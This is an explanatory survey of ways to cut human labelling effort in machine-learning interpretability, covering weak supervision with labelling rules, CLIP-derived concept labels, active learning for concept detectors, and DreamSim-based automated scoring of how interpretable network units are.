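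Nobody knows in advance how accurate each rule is, and there are no true labels to check it against. But accurate rules tend to agree with each other, so a program can estimate their accuracies from how often they agree. Write *y* for the true label and *v*ᵢ for the vote of rule *i*, with yes as +1 and no as −1. If the rule is right with probability *p*ᵢ, the average of *v*ᵢ*y* is *a*ᵢ = 2*p*ᵢ − 1. If two rules make their errors independently, then

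$$\text{average of } v_i v_j = a_i a_j$$

because *y*² is always 1. The left side needs no true labels. With three rules there are three such averages, *m*₁₂, *m*₁₃ and *m*₂₃, and three unknowns. The solution for the first rule is

$$|a_1| = \sqrt{\frac{m_{12}\, m_{13}}{m_{23}}}$$

Three rules with accuracies of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 have *a* values of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, so the averages are *m*₁₂ = 0.24, *m*₁₃ = 0.12 and *m*₂₃ = 0.08. For the first rule, the formula gives √(0.24 × 0.12 / 0.08) = 0.6, which matches its accuracy of 0.8. The formula doesn't give the sign of *a*, because three rules that were wrong as often as these are right would agree with each other equally often. Fu and colleagues therefore assume that the rules are better than chance on average.

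These estimates need a lot of data. With 1,000 inputs, chance can move an average like *m*₂₃ by about 0.03 in either direction, which would put the estimated accuracy of the first rule anywhere from 0.76 to 0.88. With 100,000 inputs, the estimate would be within about 0.01 of the true accuracy. The inputs don't need labels, so they are usually cheap to collect.

The next step is to combine the votes on each input. A rule that is right with probability *p* multiplies the odds of a yes by *p*/(1 − *p*) if it votes yes, and divides them by the same amount if it votes no. It is easier to add logarithms:

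$$\log \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} = \log(\text{prior odds}) + \sum_i v_i \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

An abstention counts as *v*ᵢ = 0. Suppose the three rules vote yes, yes and no, and yes and no were equally likely beforehand. The odds of yes are then 4 × 2.33 ÷ 1.5, or about 6.2, which is a probability of 0.86. The prior matters a lot. If only one input in ten has the concept, the same votes give odds of 0.69 and a probability of 0.41.

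Finally, the program trains an ordinary classifier on these probabilities. The classifier can learn patterns that the rules don't cover, so it can also label inputs on which every rule abstained.

All of this depends on the rules making independent errors. Suppose the second rule is really a poor copy of the first, and gives the same vote five times out of six and the opposite vote otherwise. It is still right 70% of the time, but it adds no information. A program that assumes independence sees the two rules agreeing very often and concludes that they must be accurate:

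| Rule | True accuracy | Estimate if errors are independent | Estimate if rule 2 copies rule 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

With votes of yes, yes and no, the program would now assign yes a probability of 1. The correct probability is 0.73, because only the first and third rules count. More data would not help, since the error comes from the assumption.

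Fu and colleagues use a graph that shows which rules depend on each other, so that the program can base its estimates on independent rules. The user supplies the graph, or a program estimates it from the votes. *Pairwise Feedback for Data Programming* (2019) notes that users can also state that one rule reinforces another. In either case, someone has to think about why the rules might fail together, which is harder than judging one rule at a time.

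Writing rules can still save a lot of time. In a user study reported in *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017), subject experts built models 2.8 times faster by writing rules than by labelling examples by hand. Their models also performed 45.5% better on average than models trained on seven hours of hand labelling.

### Approving rules instead of writing them

Boecking and colleagues point out that experts find it difficult to write useful rules after the first few, and often have to read random examples to get ideas. Their method, Interactive Weak Supervision, is the one that Räuker and colleagues cite for weak supervision in their survey. A program proposes the rules, and a person only says whether each one is useful:

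1. An expert chooses a type of rule, such as "if a review contains this word, label it positive". The program generates a rule for every word that is neither too rare nor too common, and for each label.
2. The program shows the person one rule. The person answers "useful" if they think it is right more often than chance when it votes. They can also say they are unsure.
3. A group of small neural networks learns from the answers so far to predict which other rules are useful, based on how each rule votes on the unlabelled data.
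4. The program uses these predictions to choose the next rule to show.
5. After a set number of answers, the program combines the votes of the selected rules and trains a classifier.

A rule also needs to apply often enough to be useful. Boecking and colleagues show that rules can be ranked by (2*p* − 1) × *l*, where *p* is the rule's accuracy and *l* is the share of inputs on which it votes. A rule that is right 70% of the time and votes on 5% of inputs scores 0.02, while one that is right 90% of the time but votes on only 1% scores 0.008.

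The program can include rules nobody has looked at if the networks predict that they are accurate, but in the main user study it used only rules that a person had approved. Nine people with a computer science background judged rules for deciding whether Amazon product reviews and IMDB film reviews were positive. For each rule, they saw the word and the proposed label, and could also look at four short extracts.

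Boecking and colleagues compared this with active learning, where people label individual reviews instead of judging rules. They also timed people doing both tasks. Multiplying their average times by the number of answers gives a rough idea of the total effort:

| | Amazon reviews | IMDB reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Rules judged | 200 | 200 |
| Average time per rule | 8.3 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
| **Total for rules** | **28 minutes** | **20 minutes** |
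| Reviews to label for the same result | about 600 | more than 1,000 |
| Average time per review | 10.3 seconds | 24.3 seconds |
| **Total for reviews** | **1¾ hours** | **more than 6¾ hours** |

Most of the saving on IMDB comes from not having to read long reviews. The comparison favours active learning because it assumes perfect labels, whereas people mislabelled about 9% of the IMDB reviews and 2% of the Amazon reviews in the timing exercise. On the other hand, the totals leave out the time an expert needs to choose a suitable type of rule.

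People judged the rules well. After about 100 answers, classifiers built from their answers did nearly as well as those built from the answers of a simulated judge who knew every rule's true accuracy. In a larger set of simulations, a version of the method that could include rules the judge had not seen beat the alternatives on five of six text tasks and tied on the other.

Suitable rules are harder to find for images. Boecking and colleagues grouped similar photographs and treated each group as a rule that gives all its members the same label. A person could look at part of the group and see whether it was consistent. In a user study on recognising sports photographs, people again told accurate rules from inaccurate ones and did about as well as the simulated judge. But Boecking and colleagues warn that some tasks may have no type of rule that experts can judge, and that tasks with many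 categories could produce too many rules to search. They also chose text tasks that most English speakers could do, so their results provide little evidence about rules that only a specialist would understand.

Later work has tried other ways of dividing the labour. In *Nemo* (Hsieh, Zhang and Ratner, 2022), people still write the rules, but a program chooses the examples they draw on. This improved results by 20% on average over the usual approach. *Can Large Language Models Design Accurate Label Functions?* (2023) examines whether a language model can write the rules, and lists two more systems, WITAN and Darwin, in which people verify candidate rules.

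### Explanations built from fraud rules

*Weakly Supervised Multi-task Learning for Concept-based Explainability* (Belém, Balayan and colleagues, 2021) used rules to train a model that explains its own decisions. The researchers, from the fraud-detection company Feedzai, wanted to give fraud analysts reasons such as "suspicious payment" instead of technical codes. Their network first predicts which of 14 concepts apply to a transaction, then uses those predictions to decide whether it is fraud.

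Training such a network requires concept labels. The company had fraud records for millions of transactions but concept labels for only about 1,300. It also had a set of fraud rules and a record of which rules each transaction had triggered. The researchers linked each rule to one or more concepts, and experts checked the links. For example, the rule "User tried *n* different cards last week" implies both a suspicious customer and a suspicious payment. This produced concept labels for millions of transactions with far less human effort than labelling them by hand.

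The labels were poor, however. Networks trained on 4.8 million transactions with these labels caught more than half of the fraud at a 5% false-alarm rate. But their concept predictions scored only 20–30% on mean average precision, which measures how well a model ranks the correct concepts above the others. Some networks trained on 842 hand-labelled transactions scored above 50%. One likely reason is that the rule-based labels often disagreed with the human ones. Belém and colleagues gave a transaction a concept if any rule linked to that concept fired, so one bad rule was enough to mislabel it. They did not estimate each rule's accuracy or combine votes as described above.

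The researchers then continued training on the hand-labelled transactions, and the concept scores recovered. The best result was 9% better on concepts and 418% better on fraud than training on the hand-labelled data alone. The fraud figure comes from a weak comparison, because the networks trained only on hand-labelled data learned about fraud from 842 transactions, although correct fraud labels existed for millions. A fairer test would first train a network on all the fraud labels, then teach it the concepts from the 842 examples. Without that test, it is hard to tell how much the rules contributed.

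*DiConStruct* (2024) used a similar strategy to explain a separate fraud model instead of building explanations into it. Weak supervision produced a probability for each concept, and fraud analysts labelled 2,643 transactions by hand. The paper acknowledges that the need for concept labels is still a limitation.

### Image-text models as a source of labels

For images, researchers have mostly used a different source of labels that takes little human effort. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training makes the embeddings of a picture and its own caption similar, and those of mismatched pairs less similar. CLIP can therefore score how well any phrase fits any image. SigLIP, a later Google model, does the same but is trained with a different method.

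Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, used these scores in place of Broden's hand-made labels. Their method scores every image in a collection against every word on a list, such as the 20,000 most common English words. It then finds the images that most strongly activate a unit and chooses a word that fits them well but is not a good fit for every other unit too. If *B*ₖ is the set of images that activate unit *k* most strongly, the score for a word *t* is

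$$\log P(t \mid B_k) - \lambda \log P(t)$$

where λ controls the penalty for words that fit everything. The final version gives more weight to the images with the strongest activation.

The researchers tested CLIP-Dissect on output units, whose correct names are known because each one stands for a category. On a network that recognises places, it correctly named 58% of the units it could be tested on, compared with 44% for Network Dissection with the same list of concepts. It also named the units in five layers of another network in under 4 minutes, compared with more than 4 hours for Network Dissection. This saves computer time, but the larger saving is that nobody has to outline concepts in images.

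Units inside the network are harder to describe. Oikarinen and Weng checked 500 at random and found that the descriptions fit well for 65.5%. They warn that the method ignores where in the image a unit is active, may fail on specialised images such as astronomical ones, and cannot adequately describe a unit that does several things. The last problem also affects Network Dissection.

*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) uses CLIP to build networks that are easier to explain from the start. A concept bottleneck model first scores a list of named concepts, then makes its decision from those scores alone. Earlier versions needed hand-made labels for every concept. In this version, the language model GPT-3 suggests the concepts, for instance by listing the most important features for recognising a lemon, and CLIP supplies the scores for training. The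 program drops any concept whose scores it cannot learn to match well enough.

The resulting model classified 72% of test images correctly on ImageNet, a standard dataset with 1,000 categories, compared with 74% for a similar model without named concepts. People had to write only two example answers for GPT-3. But the model could reach the right category using a concept score that doesn't measure the concept it is named after.

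### Checking these labels against people

CLIP often appears to recognise the kind of bird in a photograph and assume that it has the usual parts. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compared CLIP's scores for a given part between images of the same category that showed the part and images that did not. On CUB, a dataset of bird photographs with detailed human labels, both groups had an average score of 15.6. Across the datasets, CLIP gave the higher score to an image without the part 40–50% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

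Accuracy on the final task can hide this problem. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew (2026) trained classifiers on people's labels for each photograph, and they identified only about 37% of species correctly. The label-free model reached 74% on the same dataset. The figures are not directly comparable because that model used a different list of concepts, but the gap suggests that its concept scores carry information about the species beyond the concepts they are named after. In Saralajew's tests, limiting a network to small patches of the image reduced the accuracy recoverable from its concept scores from 72% to 43%.

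Human labels contain errors too. Many models are trained on CUB labels that describe a whole species, and Saralajew found that these agree with the labels for individual photographs only about 82% of the time. For example, a bird may be facing away, which hides a feature of its species. Some apparent errors in machine-made labels may therefore be errors in the human labels they are compared with.

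Even so, *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) concluded that image-text models were not yet an accurate substitute for expert labels. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) combined expert labels with an image-text model, CLIP. They used CLIP's embeddings but ignored its concept scores. Experts labelled a small share of the images, and a statistical model spread those labels to images with similar embeddings. Across four datasets, this predicted concepts more accurately than methods that relied on image-text models alone, even with only 1% of the images labelled. Labelling 1% can still be a lot of work, because in a dataset the size of CUB it means labelling 312 concepts in each of 59 training images, or about 18,400 labels.

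Relying on CLIP alone has the same problem as the copied rule in the earlier example. Disagreements between independent rules can reveal mistakes, but CLIP's scores for thousands of concepts all come from one model, so the same mistake can affect many of them without causing a disagreement. Adding SigLIP as a second source might help, but two models trained on similar pictures and captions could easily share errors.

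*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) names units without relying on CLIP's scores. A language model suggests a concept, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the program measures how strongly the unit responds. The language model then uses the results to suggest a better concept, over ten rounds. In one case the suggestion changed from "pool table" to "weightlifting". About 25% of the names were concepts missing from the fixed lists that other methods use.

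In ResNet-50, a common image network, pictures of the concept LINE assigned to a unit activated that unit more than control images did 97% of the time, compared with 87% for CLIP-Dissect. This test also uses generated pictures, so it partly measures what LINE was designed to do. Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore checked how well the activations matched SigLIP's scores for the assigned names on each image. The correlation was only 0.08 for LINE and 0.03 for CLIP-Dissect. Either the names explain little of how the units behave across all images, or SigLIP's scores are a poor measure of how well the names fit, and these results don't show which.

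### Rules for the units of a network

Hardly any published work uses rule-based weak supervision to explain what is inside a network, though *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) suggested that tools for interpreting networks could borrow the way people write rules for weak supervision, for example to link features to concepts. In *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026), experts wrote rules about which concepts are present or absent in each category of image, but those rules explain a classifier's decisions and do not label data for testing units.

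The approach would be fairly easy to try on a language model. To test whether a feature responds to medical text, a program could propose rules based on words, websites and section headings, and a person could approve the good ones. Bricken and colleagues' formula for Arabic script was in effect one very accurate rule. Where no such formula exists, several weaker rules might be enough.

False positives would be the main difficulty, because most concepts are rare. Suppose a feature detects a concept perfectly, the concept appears in 10% of texts, and the labels are right 90% of the time whether or not it is present. Counting texts instead of pixels, the feature's IoU with the labels is 0.47, when perfect labels would give 1. If the concept appears in only 1% of texts, the IoU falls to 0.08, because there are eleven times as many false positives as true ones. To raise it above 0.5 while finding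 90% of the real cases, the rules would have to wrongly label fewer than 1 in 100 of the other texts.

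## Active learning: teaching a concept detector with few labels

When no set of rules is accurate enough, someone has to label examples. Choosing them at random wastes effort if the concept is rare. If 1% of inputs contain the concept, 100 randomly chosen examples will include about one positive. With active learning, labeling a few dozen well-chosen examples may be enough to train a small classifier, called a concept detector.

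### How the algorithm chooses

Pool-based active learning starts with a large collection of unlabelled inputs, called the pool, and repeats a simple loop:

1. Train the detector on the few labels that exist so far.
2. Run it on the whole pool and rank the inputs by how useful a label would be.
3. Ask a person to label the inputs at the top of the ranking.
4. Add these labels and retrain the detector.

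Uncertainty sampling is the most common way to rank the inputs. If the detector gives a probability *p* that an input contains the concept, its margin is

$$m = |2p - 1|$$

The margin is 0 when the detector is undecided and 1 when it is certain. The program picks the inputs with the smallest margins, so here the person would label patch C first and then D:

| Image patch | Probability of stripes | Margin |
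|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| E | 0.04 | 0.92 |

With more than two categories, the margin is the gap between the two highest probabilities. Other versions pick the input whose highest probability is lowest, or the one with the greatest entropy, −Σ*p* log *p*, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. These rules can pick different inputs. Given one input with probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 and another with 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, the margin rule picks the first, while the other two pick the second.

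Active learning can save labels. For example, suppose 1,000 patches differ only in how stripy they are, and the concept applies above some unknown cut-off. Labelling the middle patch of the range still in doubt halves that range, so ten labels are enough to find the cut-off. Labelling ten random patches instead would leave about 170 in doubt on average.

Real gains are usually much smaller. In *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, Uy (2026) trained simple classifiers on data about tumours, banknotes and telescope signals, increasing the number of labels from 20 to 120. Over that range, uncertainty sampling beat random sampling by an average of 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points. On the tumour data, the lead peaked at 2.5 points with 35 labels and had shrunk to 0.3 points by 400 labels.

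Higher accuracy did not always mean a better ranking. On the telescope data, uncertainty sampling made the classifier more accurate overall, but the share of real signals it found at a 10% false-positive rate fell by 9 percentage points. Ranking matters for concept detectors because people often use them to retrieve the inputs that best match a concept.

### ConceptExtract

*Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2021) presents ConceptExtract, a system for developers who want to know why an image model makes mistakes. The person using it decides what the concept is. Other methods find concepts by automatically grouping similar parts of images, but the groups may not mean anything to a person.

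The system cuts images into patches, runs each patch through the model and records the activations at one layer. It then arranges the patches on the screen so that patches with similar activations are close together. Colours can show where the model was right or wrong, which helps the developer spot groups of patches linked to errors.

Suppose the developer notices that many misclassified patches contain orange and black stripes. They pick some patches with stripes and some without, and can draw a rectangle around the stripes to exclude the rest of a patch. The program makes altered copies of these examples, for instance by rotating or blurring them, until it has 200 positive and 200 negative ones. It then trains a concept extractor on them, a very small network that takes the recorded activations and outputs a score from 0 to 1. The original model does not change. One round of training took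 about 50 seconds on an ordinary graphics card.

The developer then filters the patches by score and looks for mistakes. Zhao and colleagues encourage developers to label patches that the extractor got confidently wrong, because they wanted the highest-scoring patches to be reliable. Uncertainty sampling would instead select patches with scores near 0.5. In their standard procedure, the developer labels ten positive and ten negative patches in the first round, then four of each in each of three more rounds, for a total of 44.

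The researchers tested the method on a dataset of road photographs in which people had already labelled objects such as dogs and toy cars. They compared ConceptExtract with ordinary active learning, using the same network and the same number of labels. Extractors trained on patches that a user had chosen and cropped found the concepts more precisely. Even a version with 16 labels did better than ordinary active learning with 44.

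The comparison does not separate the effect of letting the user choose patches from the effect of the rectangles, because ordinary active learning had neither. It also counts labels rather than time, so it would miss the work of a user who scans hundreds of patches to find four useful mistakes.

Some concepts were hard to learn however many labels the extractor had. For toy cars, precision fell below 50% after the top 50 patches even with every available label. The road model's activations were probably the cause. The model had learned only to separate lost cargo, road and background, a task that hardly requires distinguishing a toy car from a dog. With activations from VGG-16, a network trained to recognise many kinds of object, precision in the top 50 patches rose from about 0.4 to 0.7 for toy cars and from 0.5 to 0.9 for dogs. A developer could use VGG-16 to find the toy cars, but that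 would not show whether the road model represents them.

### Using a concept to find a fault

Once the extractor works, ConceptExtract uses it to calculate a TCAV score, which measures how much a concept matters when the model predicts a given category. It also uses the extractor to find the 50 patches with the highest scores, then finds the photographs they came from and shows which categories the model confuses in those photographs.

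Zhao and colleagues tried this on ResNet-101, an image classifier, using 200 photographs from each of the ten categories it handled worst. Stripes mattered for tigers, tiger cats and tabby cats, which the model often confused. Human faces mattered for the tench, a fish, because many of the training photographs show people holding one.

They also compared ResNet-101 with DenseNet, which did better on images with faces but worse on images with sky. Averaging the two networks' predictions gave 81.8% accuracy, compared with 80.5% and 80.0% for the networks individually. The improvement is weak evidence for the concept analysis, because averaging two good networks often helps anyway.

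The second case study led to a change in training. A network that looks for lost cargo on roads sometimes missed objects in the shade of trees. The researchers trained an extractor for "shadow", used it to confirm that the network did worse on images with shadows, and then retrained the network with artificial shadows added to the cargo. Scores are the intersection over union, in percent:

| Network | Training | Lost cargo | Road |
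|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-FCN | Original | 50.6 | 75.8 |
| DenseNet-FCN | With added shadows | 53.1 | 83.6 |
| DeepLabV3+ | Original | 57.4 | 82.8 |
| DeepLabV3+ | With added shadows | 58.6 | 82.8 |

The extractor helped the researchers turn a hunch about a few photographs into a change that improved two networks. But they did not compare shadows with any other alteration, so part of the gain may come from more varied training images.

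Zhao and colleagues say they do not know which parts of the interface help most, such as the layout of the patches or the option to explore groups of them. They also say the interface would not scale to many more images or categories and needs a full evaluation in real use. Their outside feedback came from one industry expert who watched a demonstration by video call.

### Choosing which models to test on people

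Active learning can also reduce the number of user studies. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) wanted to find the model that people understand most easily among hundreds of similarly accurate ones. They measured ease of understanding by how long people took to work out a model's prediction for a given input. Testing every model this way would be too expensive.

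They therefore used a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates the result for an untested model from the results for similar ones. It gives both an expected response time μ and an uncertainty σ. The program next tests the model with the lowest value of

$$\mu - \kappa\sigma$$

where κ controls how much uncertainty counts, and was 1 in their experiments. Suppose one model has an expected time of 20 seconds with an uncertainty of 2, and another 24 seconds with an uncertainty of 9. They score 18 and 15, so the program tests the second. It looks slower, but it could turn out to be much faster.

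The researchers trained 500 decision trees, which are flowcharts of simple questions, for each of two tasks: deciding whether a mushroom is edible and predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For each task, the program chose ten trees in turn, and seven or nine machine learning researchers answered eight questions about each one. Response times tended to fall as the search went on, but with so few participants the differences were not statistically significant.

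For mushrooms, the search ended at a tree with few questions and short paths, and for income, at one that used few facts about the person. A researcher who had picked one measure of simplicity in advance could have chosen the wrong tree for one of the tasks.

Lage and colleagues had hoped to use paid online workers, but the workers' answers varied too much. In a pilot study, 33 people averaged 31.6 seconds on one tree and 24 people averaged 30.9 seconds on another, a difference well within the margin of error. A full search with groups of that size would have cost around $1,000. The researchers also tested the method on neural networks only in simulations, not with people. In such a test, people would see a small decision tree that imitates the network near one input, and a tree can be quick to read even if it imitates the network poorly.

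### Choosing which images need attention maps

In *Increasing Interpretability of Neural Networks By Approximating Human Visual Saliency*, Boyd, Trabelsi and colleagues (2024) sought an attention map for each image, which gives more detail than a label by marking the areas that matter for deciding what the image shows. A network can learn to rely on those areas instead of on a background that happens to appear with the right answer.

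During training, a program calculates which areas the network relies on and compares them with the human map. The network tries to minimise

$$(1-\alpha)\,D - \alpha \log p$$

where *D* is the difference between the two maps, *p* is the probability the network gives to the correct category and α sets the balance. The researchers trained two networks. One had α = 0.9, which favours accuracy, and its predictions determined which images people should annotate next. The other had α = 0.1 and learned to draw maps like a person's.

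Each round added 5% of the images. People supplied labels and maps until 20% of the images had both. After that, they supplied only labels, while the second network drew the maps and was retrained as the collection grew. On five datasets, the final networks relied on the human-marked areas about as much as networks trained with human maps for every image, with similar accuracy. In the CUB bird dataset, which has 4,794 training images, 20% is about 960 human maps.

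The 80% reduction applies only to maps, because people still label every image that the program selects. Once every image has a label, the total time falls by 73% if a map takes ten times as long as a label, and by 53% if it takes twice as long. Boyd and colleagues could not measure the real saving, because they used existing annotations, which had no recorded times.

The method also worked when the program chose images at random, so most of the saving seems to come from the network that draws maps, which stands in for the human annotator, rather than from the choice of images. *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance* puts more emphasis on choosing what experts label. Younesian et al. (2026) ask experts to mark the important parts of a network diagram, such as a molecule's, where the model's own explanation is most uncertain.

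### Uncertainty is least reliable at the start

A detector trained on a handful of labels often has a poor idea of what it doesn't know. Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland (2024), in *Uncertainty Herding*, compared several methods with random sampling on five image datasets. Their own method favours inputs that resemble many others about which the model is uncertain. When labels are few, it largely ignores the model's uncertainty and looks for representative inputs. The table gives the average gain in accuracy over random sampling, in percentage points:

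| Method | Labels | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | DomainNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest margin | Few | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Smallest margin | Many | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Uncertainty Herding | Few | 5.5 | 5.5 | 3.1 | 7.4 | 11.2 |
| Uncertainty Herding | Many | 3.0 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

Starting with typical examples or measuring disagreement among several classifiers can also help, but more sophisticated estimates of uncertainty may not. In the tabular data experiments in *probly* (2026), none of these estimates beat an ordinary model with margin sampling, and most did not even beat one with random sampling.

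Results for concept labels are more encouraging. Debole and colleagues' method, which spreads expert labels to similar images, worked better when the program chose which concepts the experts should label than when the choice was random, although the random version still beat the competing methods. Rare concepts may benefit most. *Active Learning under Simulated Class Imbalance and Label Shift* (2026) tested methods for outlining objects in images and found clear gains over random sampling mostly in pools where the target was rare.

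Inputs that the detector is uncertain about are often hard for people to label too, like the faint curves that Cammarata struggled with. Uy simulated this by making label errors more common on difficult examples. On the tumour data, these errors reduced the advantage of uncertainty sampling by about one percentage point more than random errors at the same rate did. On the other two datasets, they made no clear difference. Uncertainty sampling still had an advantage on average even with 30% of labels wrong.

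### A sample that does not represent the pool

Active learning picks unusual inputs, so the labelled sample does not represent the pool. Half the labels in ConceptExtract are positive, even if only 1% of patches contain the concept. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) found that training on such a biased sample can hurt simple models such as linear regression but help neural networks. The bias does, however, make the labels unsuitable for measuring how common a concept is or how well the detector works.

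Statisticians can correct for this by weighting each labelled example, but only if they know the probability that the program would select it. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) points out that many programs pick the top-ranked examples, which leaves no such probability. It recommends setting aside a separate random sample for testing and counting it as part of the labelling budget.

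Evaluating a detector can take far more labeling than training it. To find 50 positive examples of a concept that appears in 1% of inputs, someone would have to label about 5,000 random ones. A developer who looks only at the highest-scoring patches can quickly check that they contain stripes, but will not learn how many striped patches the detector missed.

### Concepts nobody looked for

The examples a person starts with also limit what the detector can find. If all the striped patches in the first round come from tigers, the detector may confidently score zebras near zero, so uncertainty sampling will never select them. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2026) describes this problem in document search. The person cannot correct the bias directly because they do not know which kinds of examples are missing.

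Whole concepts can be missing too. ConceptExtract's map of patches may help people notice something unexpected, but in the road study they saw only 2,533 of more than 4 million patches. The researchers kept roughly 1,000 that contained lost cargo and sampled the other 1,500 or so from road and background, so they could easily have missed a rare problem elsewhere in the scene.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) might help here because they learn features without anyone naming a concept first. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAEs are more useful for finding concepts nobody has specified, such as what makes people click on a headline, than for detecting concepts specified in advance. They reviewed tests, including one with 113 tasks, in which SAEs did worse than simple methods at detecting prespecified concepts. A developer could look through an SAE's features for a possible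 cause of errors, then use active learning to train a detector for it.

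## A similarity model that stands in for human raters

Active learning reduces the number of questions people have to answer. A proxy model trained on human judgements can predict their answers instead of asking them. This is most useful for questions that come up for millions of units, such as whether a person could work out what a unit responds to by looking at its activating examples.

### Choosing between two images

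Judy Borowski and colleagues designed a test for this in 2021. A participant sees nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it weakly. They then see two new images, one from each end of the range, and pick the one they think activates the unit more. If the unit responds to dog faces, a participant who has worked that out should nearly always be right, while someone guessing will be right half the time.

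In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used this test to compare nine image models. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and had about 30 people judge each of 767 randomly chosen units. Each worker did 40 real trials mixed with five obvious ones, which caught people who weren't paying attention. The dataset has more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people, though only about 76,000 passed every quality check.

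The researchers tested whether larger models are easier to understand. The largest had 13 times as many parameters as the smallest, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about 1 million. Neither more parameters nor more training images helped. With photographs as examples, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model. The newest designs did somewhat worse than the oldest, GoogLeNet, which Cammarata and colleagues studied under the name InceptionV1.

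Testing every unit this way would be expensive. GoogLeNet alone has about 7,000 units, and Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing them all would take more than 200,000 responses and cost around $25,000.

### Replacing the participant with DreamSim

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated the test. They estimate that the 2023 study cost at least $12,000. Their program replaces the human raters with DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two images look to people. DreamSim uses several vision networks to turn each image into an embedding, then calculates the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is highest when they point in the same direction. Its developers tuned it on people's judgements of which images look alike.

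The result is the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS). For each unit, the program works as follows:

1. Find the 200 images in a large collection that activate the unit most and the 200 that activate it least.
2. Divide them into 20 tasks. Each task has nine strong examples, nine weak examples and one new image of each kind. The new images are the less extreme ones in each group of 200.
3. Use DreamSim to compare each new image with all the examples.
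4. Convert the similarities into a probability of choosing correctly.
5. Average the probability over the 20 tasks.

Write *E*⁺ and *E*⁻ for the strong and weak examples, *q*⁺ and *q*⁻ for the two new images, and *s*(*q*, *E*) for the average similarity between an image and a set of examples. The program first calculates how much closer each new image is to the strong examples than to the weak ones:

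$$\Delta(q) = s(q, E^+) - s(q, E^-)$$

The probability of a correct choice depends on the gap between the two results:

$$p = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)}{0.16}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Suppose a unit responds to stripes, and DreamSim gives these average similarities in one task:

| New image | Similarity to strong examples | Similarity to weak examples | Δ |
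|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (*q*⁺) | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Weak (*q*⁻) | 0.22 | 0.30 | −0.08 |

The gap is 0.25 + 0.08 = 0.33. Dividing by 0.16 gives 2.06, so *p* is 0.89.

The published formula multiplies the gap by 0.16 instead of dividing by it, and so does the formula in an earlier version of the paper, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024). But multiplying could not have produced the reported scores. Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so the gap is at most 4, and multiplying would give a score of at most σ(0.64), or about 0.65. The paper reports an average of 0.99 for some groups of units, which division would give with a gap of about 0.74.

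Zimmermann and colleagues chose the value 0.16 using human scores for a random 5% of the units in the 2023 dataset, or about 38 units. It is the only number they fitted to that dataset. The rest of the human input comes from judgements that DreamSim's developers had already collected for a different purpose.

### How well the score matches people

For the models in the 2023 dataset, the average MIS had a correlation of 0.98 with the average human score. For individual units, the correlation was 0.80, which is close to the best possible result because the human scores are imprecise. If people would choose correctly 80% of the time for a unit in the long run, a sample of 30 answers will typically miss that figure by about 7 percentage points. The researchers simulated this noise and estimated that even a perfect measure would reach a correlation of only 0.82.

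The figure for units is the more important one. The researchers repeated the comparison with two older similarity models, LPIPS and DISTS:

| Similarity model | Correlation across models | Correlation across units |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.98 | about 0.5 |
| DISTS | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| DreamSim | 0.98 | 0.80 |

LPIPS would have looked as good as DreamSim on averages alone, because errors on single units mostly cancel out. The same caution applies to *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), in which four people and two AI models rated generated pictures for 100 SAE features. All six gave the highest scores to the same method of generating pictures, but they could still have disagreed about many of the features.

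Zimmermann and colleagues then tested whether MIS could predict results not yet collected. In each of two networks, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they picked the 42 untested units with the highest scores (0.99 on average) and the 42 with the lowest (about 0.6 on average). A new group of 236 people took the two-image test on these units. As predicted, they did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with randomly chosen units in between.

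The correlation for the new units was 0.85. Picking extreme cases tends to raise a correlation, so this doesn't mean that the score worked better than before. But the test does show that a program can find, before anyone has looked at the units, ones that people will struggle with.

### Seventy million units

The researchers calculated the score for more than 70 million units in 835 image models, which took about 1,000 hours on a single graphics processor. They estimate that the same study with people would cost over $1 billion. At the rate in the 2023 estimate for GoogLeNet, it would cost about $250 million, which is still unaffordable.

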